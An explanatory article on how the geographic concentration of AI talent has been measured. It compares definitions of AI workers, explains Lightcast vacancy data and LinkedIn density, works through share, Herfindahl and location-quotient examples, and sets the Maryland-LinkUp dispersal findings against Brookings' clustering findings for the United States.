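# Where AI talent is located: how its geographic concentration has been measured, 2016 to 2023 and since

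## What counts as AI talent, and three meanings of concentration

AI talent usually means the people who research, build or apply artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a living. Their location matters to governments, which write policies to train and attract them, and to analysts, who use their number to gauge a country's AI capabilities. No country takes a census of them, so anyone mapping them has to rely on indirect evidence such as online job advertisements, LinkedIn profiles and the author lists of scientific papers.

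These traces identify different people, so two careful counts of the same country can differ by a factor of a hundred. The word "concentration" also has three meanings in this literature, and over the same years concentration can rise in one sense while falling in another.

### Who gets counted

In October 2019, Stanford University brought together more than 150 specialists to discuss how to measure AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that the session on economics "struggled with definitional issues", which ranged from what AI is to who counts as a practitioner. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) later defined AI talent as "the human capital necessary for the production of AI systems". This definition leaves unclear whether production includes the work of product managers or of lawyers who check compliance.

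The strictest counts include only researchers who have published at a leading AI conference. Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, counts a somewhat wider group, identified from visible work such as research, data deposits and new models. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) calls these people AI authors and inventors. Its statistical yearbook, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Zeki's data exclude China.

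Many engineers who build AI systems never publish. To include them, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* whether each job needs technical AI skills and whether it contributes directly to the technical development of an AI system. They gave more weight to direct contribution, so a project manager without technical skills can still qualify. They also count a business analyst who helps a data science team develop an AI product, but not one who builds dashboards with a conceptual grasp of machine learning. They estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI developers in March 2026, or 0.3% of all workers.

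Definitions based on skill lists are broader. The methodology appendix to Stanford HAI's 2026 yearbook gives LinkedIn's current rule, which counts members as AI talent if they list at least two "AI engineering" skills, or if they hold or have ever held an AI job. The appendix also gives the rule used by Lightcast, a firm that collects job advertisements. Lightcast counts a vacancy as an AI job if it mentions any skill on a list of more than 300. The list includes neural-network software, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and "interactive kiosk", so an advertisement for an office job that asks for Copilot qualifies. Rathinam and Kinoshita applied a stricter test to Lightcast's advertisements and classed about 0.8% of American vacancies in 2025 as AI jobs, compared with 2.6% under Lightcast's own rule.

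The broadest definition takes in everyone who could plausibly help. Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021), in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, an earlier CSET study, wanted the whole pool of people who could join an AI team with minor training. They picked 54 occupations and counted each one entire, whatever share of it worked on AI. Graphic designers are in, because some of them design the interfaces of AI products, and so are people in marketing and procurement. The total came to 14 million American workers in 2018, about 9% of employment. When Rathinam and Kinoshita applied this older definition to recent data, they got nearly 28 million. (The first figure came from a census survey and the second from online profiles, so the doubling is a poor guide to growth.)

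| Who counts | People in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and inventors with visible AI work | 220,520 (2025) | Stanford HAI |
| People who build AI systems | 519,000 (March 2026) | Rathinam and Kinoshita |
| Everyone in 54 occupations that could staff an AI team | 14 million (2018) | Gehlhaus and Mutis |
| The same broad definition, recent data | Nearly 28 million (2026) | Rathinam and Kinoshita |

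The largest figure is about 127 times the smallest, though both describe the same country at nearly the same date. Both can be right because they suit different purposes: a government planning training courses may well want the large pool, while someone asking who could design a new model wants a small one. The definition probably also affects where the talent appears to be. Graphic designers and marketing managers work in every sizeable town, while conference authors tend to cluster around a few universities and laboratories, so a broad definition would probably make AI talent look more evenly spread.

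Analysts can also track each group separately. *Talent in, talent out*, a data brief from the European think tank interface based on figures from September 2025, builds on a division of AI talent into AI-literate professionals, software and data specialists, and AI researchers and engineers.

### Demand, stock, flow and output

Two analysts who agree on whom to count can still be observing different things about those people.

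Vacancies measure demand, meaning the workers employers would like to hire. An employer may fill a vacancy, withdraw it or leave it open for months, and the advertisement looks much the same in each case.

The number of people in post is the stock. It is what most readers have in mind when they hear that a country "has" so much AI talent, and it is harder to observe than demand. Some estimates of the stock lean on vacancies. Rathinam and Kinoshita got their 519,000 by adding up, over all occupations:

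AI workers in an occupation = (AI share of that occupation's vacancies) × (people employed in it)

For example, 94% of vacancies for machine learning engineers passed their test, compared with 52% of those for data scientists. The method assumes that existing jobs resemble advertised ones, which the two researchers acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI roles. If AI work makes up a larger share of advertised jobs than of existing ones, as seems likely in a growing field, the estimate will be too high.

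Flow is movement between places. Net flow is arrivals minus departures over a period, and LinkedIn scales it to the size of its membership:

Net flow per 10,000 members = 10,000 × (arrivals − departures) / LinkedIn members in the country

In the economy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI reported that by this measure the United States gained 1.2 people per 10,000 members in 2025 and Luxembourg gained 5.2. Luxembourg's rate is higher, but far fewer people moved there because it has far fewer members.

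A country's stock of AI talent can also grow while more people leave than arrive, because universities and career changes keep adding new workers. India seems to be an example. It had the largest net outflow of authors and inventors in Zeki's data for 2025, yet the share of its LinkedIn members counted as AI talent more than doubled between 2019 and 2025.

Output is what the people produce, mainly papers and patents. Stanford HAI attributed 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the United States, but could not identify a country for 39%. Among the 100 most-cited papers of that year, 46 had an author at an American institution and 41 had one at a Chinese institution. These figures count papers, not people, and Stanford HAI credits each country once per paper, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China adds one to each country's total.

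### Share, density and uneven spread

For a fixed group observed as a stock, let *x* be the AI talent in one place and *X* the AI talent in all the places counted. Let *w* be the workforce of that one place and *W* the workforce of all those places.

World share is the fraction of all counted AI talent that is in one place:

*s* = *x* / *X*

Density is AI talent as a fraction of the place's own workforce, population or LinkedIn membership:

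*d* = *x* / *w*

LinkedIn and the AI Index call density "AI talent concentration", which causes a good deal of confusion. In 2025 Israel had the highest "concentration" of the countries in LinkedIn's sample, at 2.1% of members, followed by Singapore at 1.8%. The United States, at 0.88%, was outside the top 15, although it had more than four times as many authors and inventors as any other country in Zeki's data. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) showed the same contrast when it ranked 36 countries on 42 indicators of AI activity. The United States led by a wide margin overall, and Singapore stood out once the ranking was adjusted for population.

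The third meaning is geographic concentration, or how unevenly talent is spread over all the places taken together. The simplest measure is the top-*k* share, which adds up the shares of the *k* largest places:

Top-*k* share = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ

It ignores everything below the cut-off. The Herfindahl index, which economists also use to study market competition, takes in all *n* places by squaring each share and adding the squares:

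*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Squaring gives the large places extra weight. The index equals 1 when one place has everything and 1/*n* when *n* places have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/*H*, is the number of equal-sized places that would give the same score.

A further measure, the location quotient, describes one place at a time. It divides the place's share of AI jobs by its share of all jobs, which comes to the same thing as dividing its density by the overall density:

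*LQ* = (*x* / *X*) / (*w* / *W*) = *d* / (*X* / *W*)

A value above 1 means that the place specialises in AI.

A hypothetical example with four places shows how these measures can give different results. The places' workforces stay the same between the two dates, while total AI talent doubles from 10,000 to 20,000.

| Place | Workforce | AI talent | Share | Density | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
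| A | 1,000,000 | 6,000 → 9,000 | 60% → 45% | 0.60% → 0.90% | 3.00 → 2.25 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 2,000 → 5,000 | 20% → 25% | 0.20% → 0.50% | 1.00 → 1.25 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1,000 → 3,000 | 10% → 15% | 0.10% → 0.30% | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| D | 2,000,000 | 1,000 → 3,000 | 10% → 15% | 0.05% → 0.15% | 0.25 → 0.38 |
| All | 5,000,000 | 10,000 → 20,000 | 100% | 0.20% → 0.40% | 1.00 |

Density rises in every place, so someone using LinkedIn's vocabulary could truthfully report that AI talent concentration went up everywhere. But the top-1 share falls from 60% to 45%, and the top-2 share from 80% to 70%. The Herfindahl index falls from 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42 to 0.2025 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.31. Its inverse, which gives the equivalent number of equal places, rises from 2.4 to 3.2. Someone using any of these measures could truthfully report that talent dispersed.

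Place A's location quotient also falls, even though its density rose by half, because density across the four places doubled. But A has not obviously lost anything, since it still has 4,000 more AI workers than B. A and D are converging if we compare the ratio of their densities, which fell from 12 to 6, but not if we compare the difference, which grew from 0.55 to 0.75 percentage points.

Shares also depend on which places are in the data. If the data omit B, A's share becomes 75% at the first date and 60% at the second, but A's density is unaffected. Zeki's data and LinkedIn's country sample both omit China, so a "world share" from either one overstates the share of every country that remains. Boundaries matter too, since merging C and D into one place raises the first-date Herfindahl index from 0.42 to 0.44 even though nobody has moved.

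American job markets rank differently by share of AI vacancies than by specialisation in AI. According to Stanford HAI, California had the largest share in 2025, with 17.2% of the country's AI vacancies, down from over 25% in 2012. AI skills appeared in 4.26% of the state's vacancies, against 2.56% nationally, which gives it a location quotient of about 1.7. Washington, D.C., had only 1.4% of the national total but was the most specialised, with 6.18% of its vacancies for AI jobs, a quotient of 2.4.

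### Why 2016 to 2023

Much of the evidence on how AI talent has shifted compares 2016 with 2023. In 2016, the hiring boom around deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was still in its early years. 2023 was the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) helped make this comparison common by listing each country's density of AI talent on LinkedIn in 2023 beside its percentage change since 2016. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the same two years in its methodological note *LinkedIn data*, which shows women's share of AI talent rising from 24.9% to 26.7%.

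The period from 2016 to 2023 suits some measures better than others. LinkedIn's migration data begin in 2019, so they miss the first three years. Comparisons of vacancies that stop in 2023 end in a dip, because the AI share of American job advertisements fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, then reached 2.6% by 2025. Stanford HAI now compares LinkedIn densities in 2019 and 2025.

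## Counting AI jobs from online vacancies across countries

Most international figures on AI vacancies, including those showing the dip in 2023, come from one company, Lightcast. It began as Burning Glass Technologies, merged with Emsi and took its present name in 2022. It has contributed vacancy figures to the AI Index since 2021.

Official statistics are hard to use for counting AI workers because they have no separate occupation for them. Labour force surveys, for example, put statisticians, many of whom have AI skills, in the same category as actuaries who run pension funds (Green and Lamby, 2023, *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*). Job advertisements are more detailed, since employers usually list the skills they want. But turning millions of advertisements into one percentage per country takes several steps, and each can introduce errors.

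### From advertisement to percentage

Lightcast's software copies job advertisements from employers' websites, government sites and job boards, often daily. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index put the number of sites at over 51,000, while Cal State LA's *Lightcast Analyst Reports* (2026), a university guide to the company's data, puts it at over 220,000. The software misses jobs advertised only offline, such as on a sign in a restaurant window or through a union hiring hall. Lightcast compared its American data with the government's survey of job openings and concluded that its data represent more than 99% of labour demand. But Green and Lamby expected the data to overstate the AI share slightly, because employers are more likely to advertise skilled jobs online. The bias is probably larger in countries where less hiring happens online.

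The same vacancy often appears on several sites, so Lightcast removes duplicates within each site and then across sites over a 60-day window. A recruiter's reworded copy may still count as a second vacancy, and two real openings with identical wording may count as one. If AI jobs take longer to fill than other jobs, employers may repost them after the 60 days, which would inflate the AI share.

Next, Lightcast's software matches the text of each advertisement against a list of more than 30,000 skills. But employers leave out skills that the job title already implies, and Green and Lamby cite evidence that firms sometimes ask for rarer skills than the job needs when they have plenty of applicants. In *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, an article for Lightcast, Magrini (2025) adds that employers are still working out what they need from AI. Language also makes matching difficult. When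 Green and Lamby applied an American list of AI skills to Canadian advertisements, some of the skills never appeared.

Lightcast then applies the one-skill rule described earlier, which O'Kane (2024) calls a "basket-of-skills" approach. On the 2024 edition's list, "servomotor", "screen reader" and "remote sensing" counted as much as deep learning, so an advertisement for a technician to maintain industrial motors could count as an AI job. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the series, the definition also includes work on AI ethics and governance.

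The looseness of this rule seems to matter more than it used to. Green and Lamby describe earlier OECD work that required two skills from different categories, and its estimates for the years up to 2019 were only slightly below those from one-skill rules. But the stricter test that Rathinam and Kinoshita applied to American vacancies from 2025 gave less than a third of Lightcast's figure. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough. The gap has probably widened partly because advertisements for people who only use AI tools now name those tools.

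Small errors have large effects here because AI jobs are rare. An OECD working paper, *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, put them at less than 1% of all online vacancies. If 1% of vacancies are AI jobs and the rule wrongly counts 0.5% of the rest as AI jobs, the measured share is about 1.5%, which is about 50% too high.

Lightcast also assigns each vacancy to a place. Assigning a job to the wrong city doesn't affect the national figure, but it can distort comparisons between cities. Lightcast revised its method for assigning cities in January 2026. Remote jobs are hard to assign to a city or country because the person hired may live far from the address in the advertisement.

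The last step is a division:

AI vacancy share = 100 × (AI vacancies / all vacancies)

The result describes the mix of hiring within one country. It is closer to density than to world share, but it counts advertisements, not people.

### National shares from 2014 to 2025

Stanford HAI's 2024 edition charted AI jobs as a share of online vacancies in 14 countries from 2014 to 2023. The United States had the highest share in 2023, at 1.6%, followed by Spain at 1.4% and Sweden at 1.3%. New Zealand had the lowest, at 0.5%. The chart in the next edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025), covered 21 places and put Singapore far ahead. Stanford HAI put the 2025 shares at 4.7% in Singapore, 3.5% in Hong Kong and 2.6% in the United States.

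The table gives AI vacancies as a percentage of all vacancies in the latest year each edition covers. A dash means the edition did not include that place.

| Place | 2023 (2024 edition) | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | – | 3.27 | 4.69 |
| Hong Kong | – | 1.89 | 3.48 |
| Luxembourg | – | 1.99 | 3.43 |
| Spain | 1.35 | 1.24 | 3.31 |
| Canada | 1.05 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
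| Sweden | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.77 |
| United States | 1.62 | 1.79 | 2.56 |
| United Kingdom | 0.85 | 1.26 | 1.93 |
| Australia | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Switzerland | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Belgium | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Italy | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Netherlands | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| France | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Austria | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| New Zealand | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

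Among the 14 countries in the 2024 edition's chart, the United States fell from first place to fourth in two years, behind Spain, Canada and Sweden. It ranked ninth among all the places covered in 2025, but five of the eight ahead of it were not in the earlier chart. (The table omits two of the eight, Poland and the United Arab Emirates.)

Even that comparison is unreliable, because Lightcast keeps changing how it produces the figures. For the 2024 edition, it changed its method slightly and updated its list of AI skills. That edition put the American share for 2023 at 1.6%, but in the next year's edition Kariuki put it at 1.4%. Combining the older edition's figure for 2023 with the newer one's figure for 2024 gives a rise from 1.6% to 1.8%. The newer edition alone gives a rise from 1.4% to 1.8%, about twice as large.

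The changes before the 2026 edition were bigger. In November 2025 Lightcast introduced a new model for tagging skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch advertisements. In January 2026 it added new national sources of vacancies, which raised its estimated Dutch total for 2024 by 30%. Lightcast also added 24 skills to the AI list and a new group for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to its *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most advertisements that mention AI agents presumably mention AI too, so the longer list may not have changed the totals much.

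Adding new sources of vacancies can distort the trend. In the Netherlands, the AI share appears to fall from 1.25% in 2024 to 1.04% in 2025. If none of the extra Dutch vacancies were AI jobs, the 2024 share with the new sources included would have been about 1.25 / 1.3 = 0.96%, and the apparent fall would really be a small rise. The new sources surely contained some AI jobs, so the actual change was probably somewhere between the two. The new tagging model makes the years even harder to compare.

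Spain's share jumped from 1.24% to 3.31% between the two editions, and part of that rise may come from the new tagging model, which covers Spanish. The shares of Chile and Mexico also rose sharply, from 0.65% to 2.41% and from 0.73% to 1.38%. Better tagging can't be the whole explanation, because the shares of Canada and Sweden roughly doubled too, although Lightcast announced no new model for English or Swedish, while the French and Dutch figures fell despite the new model. Published figures from separate editions can't establish how much of Spain's rise is due to better tagging.

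Stanford HAI notes that counts for past years may differ from those in earlier editions but that year-over-year trends remain consistent. Lightcast gave a similar assurance about the new sources, but told users to expect shifts from the tagging model. Trends are therefore best measured with figures for every year from a single edition, and even then sudden jumps outside the English-speaking countries warrant some suspicion.

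### Why the American share fell in 2023

The fall in the American share from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023 doesn't have this problem, since both figures come from the 2024 edition. The share fell by a fifth in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when interest in AI was growing rapidly. Taken at face value, this might suggest that AI work was leaving the United States or disappearing.

A change in who was advertising could produce the same fall. The national share is a weighted average over employers:

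AI vacancy share = sum over employers of (employer's share of all vacancies × AI share of that employer's vacancies)

Suppose a large technology employer posts 10% of a country's vacancies, and AI jobs make up 11% of that employer's vacancies and 1% of all other firms' vacancies. The national share of AI jobs is 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.0%. If the large employer cuts back until it posts only 6% of all vacancies, the share falls to 0.06 × 11% + 0.94 × 1% = 1.6%, although no employer has changed the mix of jobs it advertises. The share also falls to 1.6% if the large employer still posts 10% of vacancies but advertises for more drivers and fewer data scientists, so that AI jobs make up only 7% of its vacancies. In both cases, no AI work has moved to another country, and no one has necessarily lost a job.

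Lightcast thinks both things happened. It named Amazon, Deloitte, Capital One, the recruitment firm Randstad and the health insurer Elevance Health as leading AI employers that had posted fewer vacancies overall. Amazon's mix of vacancies had also shifted away from software developers and data scientists and towards delivery drivers, packers and mailroom workers. Hatton's article on Lightcast's website, *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*, called this "one potential explanation". Stanford HAI wrote in its main text that Lightcast "speculates" about the cause, but the chapter's summary attributed the fall to leading AI firms without saying that this was speculation.

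The figures by industry support part of this account. In retail, where one would expect to find Amazon, the AI share of vacancies fell from 1.06% to 0.48%. In the information sector, which has the highest share, it fell only from 4.81% to 4.63%. Demand for generative AI skills rose more than tenfold at the same time, but only to 0.05% of vacancies.

But the fall was broader than five companies would suggest. The AI share dropped in 13 of the 15 industries, including manufacturing (by 19%), mining (33%) and agriculture (45%), and none of the five employers is in those three industries. It also dropped in most of the other countries in Lightcast's data. Deloitte, Amazon and Randstad hire internationally, but Capital One and Elevance Health are mainly American businesses. A general slowdown in technical hiring may also have contributed. Lightcast could test its explanation by recalculating the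 national share without the five employers, but neither Hatton nor Stanford HAI gives that figure.

The American share recovered in 2024 and kept climbing, which favours Hatton's view that the fall interrupted a longer rise. A study ending in 2023 could easily have mistaken a change in the mix of advertisements for a change in where employers want AI talent.

### From vacancies to people in post

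To count AI workers rather than AI vacancies, researchers can combine job advertisements with official employment data. Rathinam and Kinoshita did this for the United States, after Green and Lamby had done it for 24 countries. Green and Lamby defined the AI workforce as people with the skills to develop and maintain AI systems, whether or not their current job uses those skills.

They used the same kind of sum over occupations, with employment figures from labour force surveys. A vacancy counted if it asked for at least one skill on a published list based on Lightcast's own:

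AI workforce of a country = sum over occupations of (AI share of American vacancies in the occupation × people employed in the occupation in that country)

Green and Lamby applied each occupation's American AI share to every country, because the skill list was in English and researchers had checked Lightcast's data for only some of the other countries. Software developers, for example, had an AI share of 4.9%. That occupation therefore adds 0.05 × 4.9% = 0.245 percentage points to the estimated AI share of a country's workforce if 5% of its workers are software developers, and 0.098 points if 2% are. The estimate doesn't account for differences between countries in what software developers work on.

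The average across the countries was 0.34% of employment in 2019, up from 0.07% in 2011. The paper's abstract gives less than 0.3%, and its summary describes the share as almost tripling, so figures quoted from the study may differ. The United Kingdom and northern Europe had the highest shares, around 0.45%, while Greece, Italy, Spain and Portugal were below 0.27%. The United States had 0.37%.

ITIF's *US Ranks 10th Among OECD Countries in Share of Employees With AI-Related Skills* (2023), a commentary from a technology think tank in Washington, treated the American position as a cause for concern. The ranking doesn't support that conclusion, because the method assumes that the AI share within each occupation is the same in every country. It shows only which countries have many statisticians, software developers and similar workers, and would not show an American lead in how much AI work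 those people do. Such a lead probably existed, since when Green and Lamby applied the same skill list to vacancies in the United Kingdom, which ranks first, they found a lower AI share within occupations than in the United States.

Green and Lamby found that almost all the growth in the AI workforce since 2011 came from rising AI shares within occupations, and very little from people moving into technical occupations. But the shares for both years come from American job advertisements, so the estimated growth in Greece or Portugal mostly reflects changes in those advertisements.

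Green and Lamby acknowledged the bias and called their estimates an upper bound. Other countries probably have lower AI shares than the United States, which would make the estimates too high. Expanding firms post more vacancies, and if they are also newer and more interested in AI, the estimates are too high for that reason as well. These estimates, too, rely on the untested assumption that existing jobs resemble advertised ones. The closest evidence for it is an American finding that the education requirements in job advertisements match the education of workers in the same occupation.

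Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians had the highest AI share of online vacancies, at 5.2%, but animal producers were also in the top ten. Few farms advertise online, and those that do tend to want technical staff. Multiplying the AI share of those few advertisements by the number of all animal producers therefore counts some farm workers who have never used an AI system as AI workers.

To check that American AI shares really were higher, Green and Lamby tried a method that needs no list of AI skills. It was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method also used in spam filters. For a vacancy with skills *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it calculates a score for the class of AI jobs:

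Score(AI) = P(AI) × P(*s*₁ | AI) × P(*s*₂ | AI) × …

P(AI) is the proportion of all vacancies that are AI jobs, and P(*s*₁ | AI) is the proportion of AI jobs that ask for skill *s*₁. The classifier calculates the same kind of score for non-AI jobs and picks the class with the higher score. Green and Lamby's version also took account of skills that were absent. They estimated the proportions separately for each country, treating every vacancy that mentioned machine learning as an AI job.

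A list of AI skills is an extreme version of this, in which one listed skill is enough to count a vacancy as an AI job and all other skills are ignored. The classifier can instead weigh Python, statistics and data analysis together. But it treats skills as independent of one another, which Green and Lamby call "almost certainly wrong". It found lower AI shares outside the United States, which supports their claim of an upper bound. However, it relied on the skills that Lightcast had already tagged. If the tagging missed more skills in Italian or German advertisements than in English ones, the classifier would also have found fewer AI jobs among them.

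Green and Lamby's figure of 0.37% for the United States in 2019 is higher than Rathinam and Kinoshita's 0.3% for 2026, although demand for AI skills rose strongly in between. This is probably because Green and Lamby count everyone with AI skills, not only those whose jobs contribute to building AI systems.

### Missing hires and missing countries

Vacancy data can't show whether anyone was hired or where a new employee came from. An AI vacancy in Singapore counts the same whether the company fills it with someone from Bangalore or a local graduate, but only the first hire moves AI talent from one country to another.

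The most sought-after researchers often change jobs without any advertisement. Kariuki lists two cases from 2024. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million to license its models. Google hired the founders and part of the research team of Character.AI in a deal worth about $2.5 billion. In July 2025, according to Stanford HAI, Google also hired key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees. Such deals can move a whole research group to another employer in a week without changing the vacancy figures. They involve few people, but those people matter a good deal to anyone asking who can build the most advanced models.

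The published series also omits many countries. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition covers 22 places, with no figures for mainland China, India, Japan, South Korea or Israel. Lightcast collects data from more countries than these. Its notice about new sources mentions Indian vacancies, and TechIntelPro's *Lightcast Expands Global Labor Market Data to 165 Countries* reports much wider coverage. The AI series may be narrower because tagging skills reliably in a country's languages is harder than collecting its vacancies. Green and Lamby's workforce estimates cover only European countries and the United States.

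China is the most serious omission from the series. Its record in the most-cited AI papers shows that it employs many capable researchers, but the series can't show whether Chinese demand for AI workers grew faster or slower than American demand. Hong Kong's 3.5% is no substitute, because Hong Kong's labour market is small and unusual.

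## Did AI jobs in the United States spread out or cluster?

Two groups used online job vacancies to study where AI jobs are in the United States, and their findings seem to conflict. Researchers at the University of Maryland, working with the job-data company LinkUp, found that AI jobs spread across the country between 2018 and 2023. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, found that jobs in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) clustered in the usual big technology cities. Both findings are probably correct, because they describe different jobs and different kinds of place, and only the Maryland study measured a change over time.

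### Two studies of the same period

LinkUp gathers job vacancies from employers' own websites. The Maryland team, led by the strategy professor Anil Gupta, gave an existing large language model extra training (fine-tuning) on these listings so that it could pick out AI jobs. The team defined an AI job as one that requires technical skills to create or use AI models, according to Axios' *America's AI job hotspots, mapped* (2024). The researchers calculated each state's share of the country's AI vacancies in 2018 and 2023 and published the results in a white paper, *From West to the Rest*.

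The table combines shares from LinkUp, Maryland Today's *Where Are the New AI Jobs?*, and *AI Jobs Grow Beyond Established Hubs*, a newsletter summary from DeepLearning.AI. Many of the figures are rounded, and the last row is the remainder.

| Place | Share of US AI vacancies, 2018 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| California | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| Washington state | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| New York and New Jersey | about 12 | about 11 |
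| Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. | about 7 | 12.7 |
| Twelve Midwestern states | about 10 | about 13 |
| Texas | about 6 | over 8 |
| Florida | about 2 | about 4 |
| All other states | about 24 | about 27 |

The number of AI vacancies in California kept rising, but the total grew faster, so the state's falling share in the table doesn't mean that jobs left California.

Brookings looked only at generative AI. In its first count, from July 2023, 60% of new vacancies were in 15 metropolitan areas, and nearly half were in six: San Francisco, San Jose, New York, Los Angeles, Boston and Seattle (Axios, *AI boom's big winners are all in four states*, 2023). Its follow-up, *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*, covered the year to July 2023 and found over 60% in ten metropolitan areas, with nearly a quarter in the San Francisco Bay Area.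 By comparison, the ten most populous metropolitan areas hold about a quarter of all Americans.

Brookings took the second count as a sign that the vacancies were "concentrating even further". That seems doubtful, because the first count covered the 11 months before July and the second covered the 12 months to the end of July, so most of the vacancies should be in both. A revision to the data could easily explain a drop from 15 areas to ten.

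The bigger limitation is that Brookings had no earlier year to compare with, since hardly any employers advertised for generative AI skills before 2022. It measured how clustered these jobs were at one time, while the Maryland team measured how the distribution of all AI jobs changed. An industry can be heavily clustered and still be spreading out. In the Maryland data, California's share fell by more than a quarter, but it still had far more AI vacancies than any other state.

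### States and metropolitan areas

A map of states can hide a lot of clustering within them. In the Maryland team's own data for the first quarter of 2024, reported by Axios, employers posted 11.7 AI jobs per 100,000 residents nationally, compared with 142.4 in San Jose, 74.4 in Seattle and 49.3 in San Francisco. San Jose's rate was 12 times the national one, and AI jobs made up about 7.5% of all new vacancies there.

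Applying those rates to the populations of metropolitan San Jose (about 1.9 million) and San Francisco (about 4.6 million) gives roughly 5,000 AI vacancies, out of about 39,000 nationally. So the dataset behind the dispersal finding puts roughly 13% of the country's AI vacancies in two neighbouring metropolitan areas with 2% of its population.

Some of the dispersal between states was also growth in other hubs. The combined share of California, Washington state, New York and New Jersey fell by about 16 percentage points between 2018 and 2023. The region around the national capital gained nearly 6 points, more than a third of that loss. LinkUp attributes this gain to demand from the Department of Defense and other federal agencies, and names contractors such as Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. The shift looks like dispersal from the West Coast on a state map, but much of it is one metropolitan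 cluster shrinking in relative terms while another grows.

Texas looks similar. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* gives Brookings' count of 22,043 AI vacancies in Dallas-Fort Worth in 2024. Kariuki's count for the whole state that year was 57,785. If the two counts are comparable, Dallas-Fort Worth had 38% of the state's AI vacancies. That share excludes Austin, whose rate per resident was more than three times the national rate.

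A single employer can give a small place a high rate of AI vacancies. Northwest Arkansas, where Walmart has its headquarters, had 24.7 AI vacancies per 100,000 residents, ahead of Raleigh and Atlanta. *Diffusion of AI Jobs Across Sectors* (2025), a later analysis from the Maryland project by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, found that Walmart advertised about 18 AI jobs for every 100 IT jobs, twice the rate of other retailers, excluding Amazon.

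The reverse happened in Washington state, which accounts for about half of the West Coast's lost share. LinkUp's explanation is that employers there had long been hiring in other states, and that Amazon and Microsoft had recently cut recruitment in Washington sharply. Only the first is dispersal in the usual sense. A hiring slowdown at two companies lowers the state's share immediately, but the share can recover just as quickly.

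The unit of geography therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all. The gains in Florida, the Midwest and the states in the last row of the table are spread over too many places to attribute easily to one or two new hubs.

### All AI jobs and generative AI jobs

In 2023 there were too few generative AI jobs to change the overall distribution of AI jobs much. Lightcast found generative AI skills in 0.05% of American vacancies, or 3% to 4% of the vacancies it classed as AI jobs. If a quarter of those generative AI vacancies were in the Bay Area, they made up about 1% of all AI vacancies. Even if every generative AI job in the country had been in California, they would have raised the state's share of AI jobs by less than the 7.5 points it fell.

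Generative AI seems to have been more clustered than the rest of the field. In Brookings' count, the Bay Area had nearly a quarter of generative AI vacancies, compared with about 13% of all AI vacancies, as estimated above. Start-ups were even more clustered. Of the 43 American companies on the 2023 Forbes list of 50 promising AI firms, Axios counted 35 in California, four in New York, two in Texas, one in Massachusetts and one operating remotely.

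Demand for generative AI skills has since grown. In 2025 they appeared in 0.41% of American vacancies, about 16% of Lightcast's AI total, which is enough for their location to affect the overall figures. Suppose California has 30% of generative AI vacancies and 15% of other AI vacancies. Its share of all AI vacancies would be about 15.6% if generative AI made up 4% of the total, and 17.4% if it made up 16%. Growth in a new, geographically concentrated kind of job can therefore raise a hub's share even if employers don't change where they post other AI jobs.

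### Does the classifier make the difference?

The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *UMD-LinkUp AI Maps Transforms AI Job Tracking with Groundbreaking Approach* (2024) says that the Maryland team's language model was more than 90% accurate when compared with manual checks, while keyword methods in earlier papers produced up to 70% false positives.

The 90% figure presumably means that over 90% of the vacancies the model picked out really were AI jobs, which would be a large improvement on keywords. The share of all vacancies labelled correctly would be a poor measure, because only 0.56% of vacancies were AI jobs by the team's count, so a program that labelled every vacancy "not AI" would be 99.4% accurate. The figure doesn't show how many AI jobs the model missed, or whether it missed more of them in some states than in others.

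But Lightcast's skill list also shows dispersal, so a better classifier can't explain why the Maryland team found it. Stanford HAI, which uses Lightcast's data, reported in its 2024 edition that California's share had declined steadily since 2019 while Texas's had risen slightly.

Where the classifier does matter is in how specialised California appears. Stanford HAI's published figures for 2023 give these location quotients (a state's AI density divided by the national one):

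California: 1.60% / 1.62% = 0.99

District of Columbia: 2.66% / 1.62% = 1.64

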